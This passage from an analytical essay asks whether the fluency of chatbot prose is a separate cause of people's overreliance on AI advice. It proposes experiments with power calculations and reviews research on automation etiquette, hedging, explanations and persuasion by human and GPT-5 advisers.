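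**Anchoring.** Some people would answer each question before seeing the chatbot's answer. Bo and colleagues used this order because they thought that showing advice alongside the question makes people less engaged and inflates overreliance. If they are right, answering first could reduce reliance for reasons unrelated to anchoring. Another group, who would never see a chatbot, could be asked whether the canal opened before or after 1871 and then to estimate the year. If their estimates moved towards 1871 as much as those of people who saw the chatbot's answer, anchoring alone could explain the effect.

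**Fluency.** Some people would read this notice: "A program chose simple or complicated wording for each answer at random. Some answers contain mistakes." The others would see only the second sentence. Both groups need the warning about mistakes because such a reminder alone can affect reliance. Bo and colleagues found that a fixed reminder to verify the advice improved how people used it on LSAT questions, but not when they estimated how many beans were in a jar.

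Crossing all four switches with the four wordings would produce 64 versions of the experiment. Running four experiments, each with one switch and eight versions, would be simpler.

### Checking that the wording worked

If awkward wording made no difference to acceptance, people might not have found it awkward. The experimenters should therefore record reading time, as Aktepe and Heck did in their studies of print contrast. They should also ask people how easy the answers were to read and how sure the chatbot sounded. Awkward wording should lower only the ratings of ease, and a hedge should lower only the ratings of sureness.

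A separate group should give these ratings, because asking people how easy a text is to read draws their attention to its ease and could lead them to discount it. This group should also answer a comprehension question about each text. People may reject an awkward answer because they misunderstand it, and the fluency account is about answers that people understand.

The experimenters would also have to test both mixed sets, in which each person sees easy and awkward answers, and uniform sets, in which each person sees only one kind. Some research suggests that ease affects belief only when it stands out by comparison, so the effect predicted by the fluency account should be most likely to appear in mixed sets. Uniform sets are closer to using a real chatbot, which writes smoothly nearly all the time. An effect that appeared only in mixed sets would therefore support the fluency account but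 make it less important in practice.

### What the results could look like

The table gives invented results, with a separate pattern for each account.

| Pattern supports | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Easy text | 75% | 55% |
| | Awkward text | 70% | 50% |
| | Easy text, with notice about wording | 72% | 52% |
| | Awkward text, with notice about wording | 72% | 52% |
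| Authority | Confident text, good record | 75% | 55% |
| | Hedged text, good record | 60% | 40% |
| | Confident text, poor record | 52% | 32% |
| | Hedged text, poor record | 50% | 30% |
| Effort | Long document | 75% | 55% |
| | Marked sentence | 90% | 20% |
| Anchoring | Chatbot's answer first | 75% | 55% |
| | Own answer first | 65% | 45% |
| None | Any version of the chatbot's answer | 70% | 50% |
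| | No chatbot | 70% | 50% |

In the fluency pattern, easy wording raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by 5 points each, and the notice removes the difference. The authority account could also explain the 5 points, if awkward prose makes the chatbot seem less expert. Results from the people who knew the chatbot's record would help tell the two accounts apart. If they judged its expertise by that record, easy wording should no longer affect their acceptance under the authority account, but it still should under the fluency account.

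The authority pattern has a similar complication, because a hedge may be useful information about a particular answer. Experimenters could remove that information by telling some people that a coin toss decided which answers to hedge. If those people still relied less on hedged answers, they would be responding to tone alone.

The gap between the two acceptance rates widens only in the effort pattern, from 20 points to 70. In the last pattern, people accept half of the wrong answers, but they give those same wrong answers just as often without a chatbot. This would support none of the accounts, because the chatbot would have had no influence.

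Some other results would also be hard to attribute to any single account. For example, if easy wording raised acceptance by 5 points and none of the switches changed that effect, then either ease matters for a reason that none of the four accounts covers, or the switches were too weak.

Bo and colleagues divide the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice, but this ratio can be misleading. In the earlier 100-answer example, it falls from 3 with the plain style (60% / 20%) to 2 with the polished style (80% / 40%), although the gap between the two rates stays at 40 percentage points.

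### How many people it would take

If wording changes acceptance of wrong answers by only about 5 percentage points, the experiment has to be large. A standard formula gives the number of judgements of wrong answers needed for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 55% and 50%, n is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

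This assumes that the judgements are independent, but someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept another. Suppose the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2. In uniform sets with four wrong answers per person, each version needs 1.6 times as many judgements (1 + 3 × 0.2). That is about 620 people per version, or 1,250 for two versions. Mixed sets need only about 620 people in total, because each person judges both versions and their general willingness to accept answers cancels out.

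Testing whether a switch removes the 5-point difference takes about four times as many people, or 2,500 with mixed sets, because it compares two differences that are each uncertain. The effort experiment could use far fewer people if easy checking has an effect even roughly as large as the one in the table. All these figures are rough because they ignore differences between questions, which is a reason to use many questions.

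By the same formula, 100 judgements of wrong answers per version are enough to detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Bo and colleagues planned for about 200 judgements per version in each task, with about half of the advice wrong, so they could easily have missed a small effect on overreliance.

The calculation also shows why researchers prefer high error rates. To collect four judgements of wrong answers from each person, they need to show that person 8 answers if 50% are wrong, 40 if 10% are wrong and 80 if 5% are wrong.

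### What real conversations add

Records of real conversations avoid the artificial error rate and task of an experiment. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 chatbot answers from 98,007 conversations, each paired with the user's next message. A language model labelled the messages, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the "checking" and "challenging" labels in a sample. When the chatbot had said something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer.

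The wording of the answer was only weakly related to these reactions. After answers with hedges, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher than after other answers (for example, 11 checks per 100 acceptances instead of 10), and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. These comparisons adjust for topic, model, answer length and other factors. After answers with strong claims of certainty, people challenged slightly more often (8%), whereas the simplest version of the authority account predicts fewer challenges. There was no clear difference in checking after these answers.

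The person and the task seem to matter more. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, people checked or challenged at least 70.6% of those replies. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%). Laboratory experiments that give everyone the same questions miss much of this variation.

But the records do not show whether an answer was right, so they cannot measure overreliance. They also leave out clicks on sources and searches elsewhere, so someone who checked an answer, found it correct and moved on would count as accepting it without scrutiny. People who left without replying do not appear in the records.

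The records also cannot show that hedges cause people to check, because a chatbot may hedge more on difficult questions, which people might check anyway. Biswas and Lin did not study ease of reading. Other researchers could calculate it from the saved text, but the same problem would arise, since difficult subjects tend to produce difficult prose.

A chatbot company could run such an experiment by randomly giving some users easier wording and recording what they do next. It could grade a sample of the answers afterwards and analyse the wrong ones, so it would not need to plant errors. If 5% were wrong, the company would need to grade about 31,000 answers per version to find 1,560 errors, and somewhat more if many came from the same users. It would also have to follow up with some users to learn what they believed or did after closing the chat.

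## Whether fluency is a mechanism earlier research did not model

Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for treating fluency as a separate cause of overreliance rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Older decision aids gave output in a fixed form, so form could not sway people more in one case than in another.
2. A chatbot's answers vary in form, and their form is only loosely tied to whether they are right.
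3. Form changes how often people accept an answer even when the content stays the same.
4. This happens because the answer feels easy to take in, and not because people save effort, infer expertise or follow an anchor.

If all four premises are true, chatbots mislead people in a way that researchers studying alarms and classifiers never had to consider. But the argument only works if "form" means the same thing throughout. If someone defended the third premise with experiments on hedges and the fourth with a theory about ease of reading, the conclusion would not follow.

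### Form in older decision aids

The first premise is true of the simplest aids, such as a fire alarm, which sounds the same whether or not there is a fire. It is less true of the aids researchers were studying twenty years ago.

Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, studied "largely unpersonified machines" used in dangerous work. Their experiment separately varied the reliability and etiquette of an automated system that advised people about aircraft engine faults. According to *Could you be a little nicer?*, a later study that compared friendly and rude tones of voice, the version with poor etiquette repeatedly interrupted the user. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, reports that people using a polite system that was right 60% of the time did nearly as well as people using a rude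 one that was right 80% of the time.

The system's manners therefore made about as much difference as 20 percentage points of reliability. But the experiment had only 16 participants. The rude system also interrupted people, which takes up attention, so it may have hurt their work without changing what they thought of its advice.

Guyton's own results were more mixed. He analysed data from 204 students who dispatched taxis or picked battlefield targets with help from a polite or a rude aid, and in some conditions people did better with the rude one. One of his findings of higher trust in the polite aid is based on a question about how well people thought they could manage without it, which measures self-confidence more than trust. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), an article from the same university with the same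 design, reports that bad etiquette can increase reliance and automation bias, and that it made the work feel harder and lowered people's self-confidence. People who doubt themselves tend to rely more on automation, so a rude aid might increase reliance by making its users doubt themselves. If so, a pleasant style does not always increase reliance.

The effect of appearances on trust was also well established by then. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed evidence that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, websites seemed more credible if they responded quickly, listed a physical address and showed photos of the organisation. Research articles seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of the author and less trustworthy with an informal one. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*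 cites Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of 127 studies of trust in automation for a set of influences that includes how easy a system is to use. *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* describes earlier findings that people trust automation more when it looks human, communicates politely and is easy to use.

Most of these features belong to a whole system. A website keeps its layout from page to page, so the layout could make people trust the site too much but could not make one false statement on it more convincing than another. The first premise therefore partly holds, with some exceptions. Lee and See mention that pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, and that people obeyed warnings more often when they sounded more urgent, even if many were false alarms. They also describe experiments in which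 people trusted a target-spotting aid less when its images were degraded. This resembles perceptual fluency, but a degraded image also contains less information, which is a good reason to trust it less.

The clearest exception is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering LSAT questions. An AI about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer and showed how confident it was. For some participants, it also explained its recommendation by highlighting words in the reviews or giving a one- or two-sentence argument for the LSAT answer.

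In tasks using beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. For beer reviews, accuracy was 88% with explanations and 89% without.

No program could yet write good explanations for LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote them. For the correct answers, the researcher drew on reasons from a test-preparation book. For the incorrect ones, the researcher wrote supporting arguments that were just as concise and had the same tone. So two years before ChatGPT appeared, people were reading arguments for wrong answers written in the same style as those for correct ones.

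Earlier researchers did study the form of outputs, including form that changed from one output to the next, but none of these experiments varied how easy the words were to read. The premise that earlier research did not model fluency therefore holds, at least for these studies, if fluency means only ease of reading.

### How a chatbot's form varies

A style is a useful sign of accuracy if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the benefit:

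odds that an answer is right, given its style = odds before seeing the style × (share of right answers with that style / share of wrong answers with that style)

Suppose 60% of the answers on an internet forum are right, and 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones are well written. Out of 100 answers, 48 are then well written and right, and 16 are well written and wrong, so a well-written answer has a 75% chance of being right. A chatbot might write 99% of both its right and wrong answers well, in which case good writing is no evidence of accuracy. Someone who judges the chatbot's writing as they would the forum's will be 75% sure of its well-written answers, even if only 60% of them are right.

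Human advisers may show more clearly than chatbots when they are arguing for a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with a human or GPT-5 adviser told to argue for a particular answer. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, human advisers persuaded participants 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% of the time when arguing for a wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between right and wrong answers was about twice as large for human advisers, although the difference between humans and GPT-5 in this gap could be due to chance. Human advisers did worst when defending a wrong answer they did not believe, succeeding 26% of the time.

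This supports the claim that the form of a chatbot's answers is loosely tied to their accuracy. However, GPT-5 was deliberately arguing a case, whereas ordinary chatbot errors are accidental.

The other half of the premise, that form varies, is harder to defend. Chatbot answers vary greatly in length and in how many reasons they give, but much less in how smoothly they read. Nearly all of them read smoothly, which is largely why smoothness is a poor guide to accuracy. It also means that smoothness cannot explain why people accept one wrong answer and reject another.

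Fluency could still make people more accepting of every answer. But the steady, professional look of a cockpit display could do the same, in which case fluency would not set chatbots apart from older aids.

### When the content stays the same

The table compares the three properties that "form" might refer to. The entries on acceptance draw on the experiments with wording, length and ease of reading described earlier.

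| | Ease of reading | Expressed confidence | Amount of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it vary within an older aid? | Hardly, apart from image quality | Sometimes, as confidence scores or urgent warnings | Yes, by 2020 |
| Does it vary within a chatbot? | A little | Little, since hedges and strengtheners are rare | A lot |
| Does it change acceptance? | No direct test, and small or no effects in related ones | Yes, strongly for hedges | Yes |
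| Does the content stay the same? | Yes, if the rewording is careful | No, a hedge weakens the claim | No, an explanation adds reasons |

No column in the table fully supports the argument. Ease of reading is the only property that experimenters can vary without changing the content, but it has the weakest evidence of an effect.

Parasuraman and Miller's experiment may be the best example of the manner of advice mattering separately from its quality. The experiment involves an aircraft system from 2004, which makes it harder to argue that earlier research did not model fluency.

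### Whether ease works through something older

Even if fluent wording did make people accept more errors, earlier theories might explain why. Anchoring is the least likely of these explanations, because wording plays no role in its simplest version.

**Fluency may make checking seem less necessary.** If smooth wording lowers the tenant's estimate of the chance of an error from 5% to 3%, the value she places on checking her lease falls from $45 to $27, and she will skip a check that costs her $30. Fluency would then be just another factor in her decision about whether checking is worth the effort.

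A defender of the fluency account can point out that the effort account does not explain where this estimate comes from. If the tenant gets it from a feeling of ease, the effort account is incomplete without the fluency account. In some cases there is also no check to skip. Reber and Schwarz's students judged statements on the spot, so saving effort can hardly explain why clearer print made them more likely to believe the statements, unless searching one's memory counts as a check. But given Aktepe and Heck's later results, the effect of clearer print may not be real.

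**Fluency may suggest competence.** Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, uses the word "fluency" but explains its effect by authority. In his reading of Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, a long and fluent explanation works as a "proxy for expertise". On this view, fluency matters because people take it as a sign of authority.

The best reply is that ease might change people's opinion of themselves rather than of the source. Koch also suggests that readers find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. The tenant might think she now understands notice periods, and feel sure of the 30 days for that reason, without any view of how much the chatbot knows. Neither the effort account nor the authority account describes this.

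Some indirect evidence supports this idea. Koch describes studies by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved LSAT-style problems with a language model. In one study, they scored about 3 points higher than a comparison figure for unaided performance but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. He also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. But neither group varied how easy the AI's output was to read. People may have felt sure of their answers because they had help from a tool they respected, which would again be an effect of authority.

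Good writing used to be evidence of a careful, knowledgeable writer. Koch notes that a novice's essay used to read like a novice's essay. People who learned over many years that careful prose usually came from careful people were reasoning correctly. Chatbots now write fluently whether or not their answers are right, but people still judge answers by the prose. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument, which makes overreliance much less mysterious because it attributes the problem to an outdated assumption rather than an illusion.

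An assumption and a feeling should respond differently to correction. People who trust a chatbot because they assume good prose comes from a good source should stop once they learn that it writes equally well about everything. Many users have presumably noticed this already. If smooth wording still sways them, something other than inference must be influencing them. Similarly, Hassan and Barber's participants believed repeated statements more even though they knew some would be repeated.

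This reply would be stronger if anyone had shown that smooth wording still sways such users. The fluency account also shares much of the objection, including the idea that people learned from experience to trust text that is easy to read. The training in *Reversing the Truth Effect* suggests that they can unlearn this. A history of reliable prose may therefore explain how people came to trust ease, while the feeling of ease explains what happens as they read. But if people learned this rule before chatbots existed, chatbots have only made it less reliable.

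### If every answer is smooth

The fluency account has another problem if, as Wänke and Hansen suggest, ease of reading affects judgment mainly when it contrasts with what the reader is used to. A person who reads fluent answers all day should stop noticing their fluency. The effect would be strongest in new users and fade with practice, so it could not explain overreliance among people who have used chatbots for years. Researchers could test whether the effect fades by following new users over several months.

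However, people also compare a chatbot's answers with other texts. The tenant's lease is full of long sentences and defined terms, while the chatbot's reply is short and clear. If a claim is more believable when it is easier to read than the text it is compared with, the reply becomes more credible and the lease less so, even though the lease is the one document that could correct the reply. The same could happen with a medical leaflet or a tax form. The contrast should shrink as language models write more of these leaflets and forms.

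The evidence for the objection may also be too limited, because the best of it concerns repeated statements, and nobody knows whether differences in prose have the same effect as repetition.

### Whether people learn to discount style

Users might also learn from a chatbot's mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested how well people do this in their third experiment, in which 420 students each received advice on five questions. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time for some students and for the wrong answer every time for others. Half of the groups were told the correct answer after each question. For the fifth, the researchers picked a question that the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

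Some students talked to the assistant, which was GPT-4.5 in the earlier experiments. Others saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer at the end.

| Form of advice | Told the correct answers? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
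| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

When people received feedback, four errors made them much more careful. Without feedback, constant errors made no clear difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, which used questions people were unsure about, the assistant persuaded 89% of them after arguing for four wrong answers and 90% after arguing for four right ones. People rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one, but they followed it just as readily.

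Bansal and colleagues may have observed the same learning with an older kind of aid. Their participants got feedback after every review. On book reviews, but not on the other tasks, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see, and the researchers suggest that people relied on it less after seeing them, however persuasive its explanations were.

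People in the two studies probably did not learn to discount style. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the one-line hint had almost no style to discount, but it also lost influence, and on the main measure this loss was not reliably different from the loss in conversations. The students seem to have learned that the source was bad, as the authority account predicts.

Feedback can also increase overreliance. Among students who talked to an assistant with a perfect record, 67% of those who knew about the record gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't know. Current chatbots are right far more often than wrong, so most of the feedback users get will make them more likely to accept the next answer. For many questions, such as how to handle a quarrel with a relative, users never get feedback.

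Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall, at 42% compared with 17%. Fluency is only one possible explanation, because a conversation also supplies reasons and answers objections. The content seems to have mattered, because on the first four questions, when students got no feedback, the assistant won 81% of its disagreements by conversation when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, it did no better when it was right. Fluency alone would not produce the difference in conversations, because the assistant presumably wrote equally smoothly whether it was right or wrong. But true and false arguments worked about equally well on questions where people had little confidence in their first answer, and those are the questions for which people are most likely to want a chatbot.

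### A new mechanism or a stronger input

Chatbots could cause more overreliance than older aids through the same mechanisms. For example, they might seem more expert than an alarm does, or make checking seem even less necessary.

The distinction can be made precise. Suppose a group of people face the same cost of checking, hold the same opinion of the source's expertise and have seen the same answer at the same point. Ease of reading has a path of its own only if

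P(accept | cost, expertise, anchor, ease) ≠ P(accept | cost, expertise, anchor)

To count as a separate mechanism, ease of reading must still help predict who accepts an answer once the other three factors are known. If it doesn't, ease may matter a great deal, but only by changing one of the three. Those three should not include how likely people think an error is, because ease of reading changes this belief, according to the fluency account. No chatbot experiment has measured everything this comparison requires.

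Even a separate path could fit within earlier theory. Lee and See wrote in 2004 that people come to trust automation by reasoning about its performance, placing it in a familiar category, or responding to it emotionally, and they considered the emotional response the most important. They also noted that little work had examined how the features of an interface affect people's feelings. A feeling of ease when reading an answer would be one such effect. Earlier researchers did not model it, and they hardly needed to when the output was an alarm or a one-word label.

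Ibrahim and colleagues make the strongest case that chatbots are different, but they too describe something closer to a stronger input to existing tendencies. They say that fluent and persuasive language turns automation bias and people's tendency to treat machines as human into new risks. Both tendencies are older than chatbots. They also had three language models sort 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. Incidents involving overreliance became more numerous as AI spread, but they made up a sustained share of the total throughout the decade. A powerful new cause of overreliance might have raised that share. But this evidence is weak, because the share also depends on how many incidents of other kinds people report.

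A better candidate for a new mechanism is a chatbot's ability to argue for any answer on demand. When a pilot doubts a false alarm, the alarm system can't give reasons to believe it. In the comparison with human advisers, GPT-5 won 83% of its first disagreements, before it had a track record, compared with 50% for humans. Its messages were about four times as long as theirs. GPT-5's advantage probably came more from the amount and quality of its explanations than from how easy they were to read. In 2020, a researcher had to write an argument for each wrong LSAT answer by hand. A chatbot can now write one for every error it makes, and another when the user objects.
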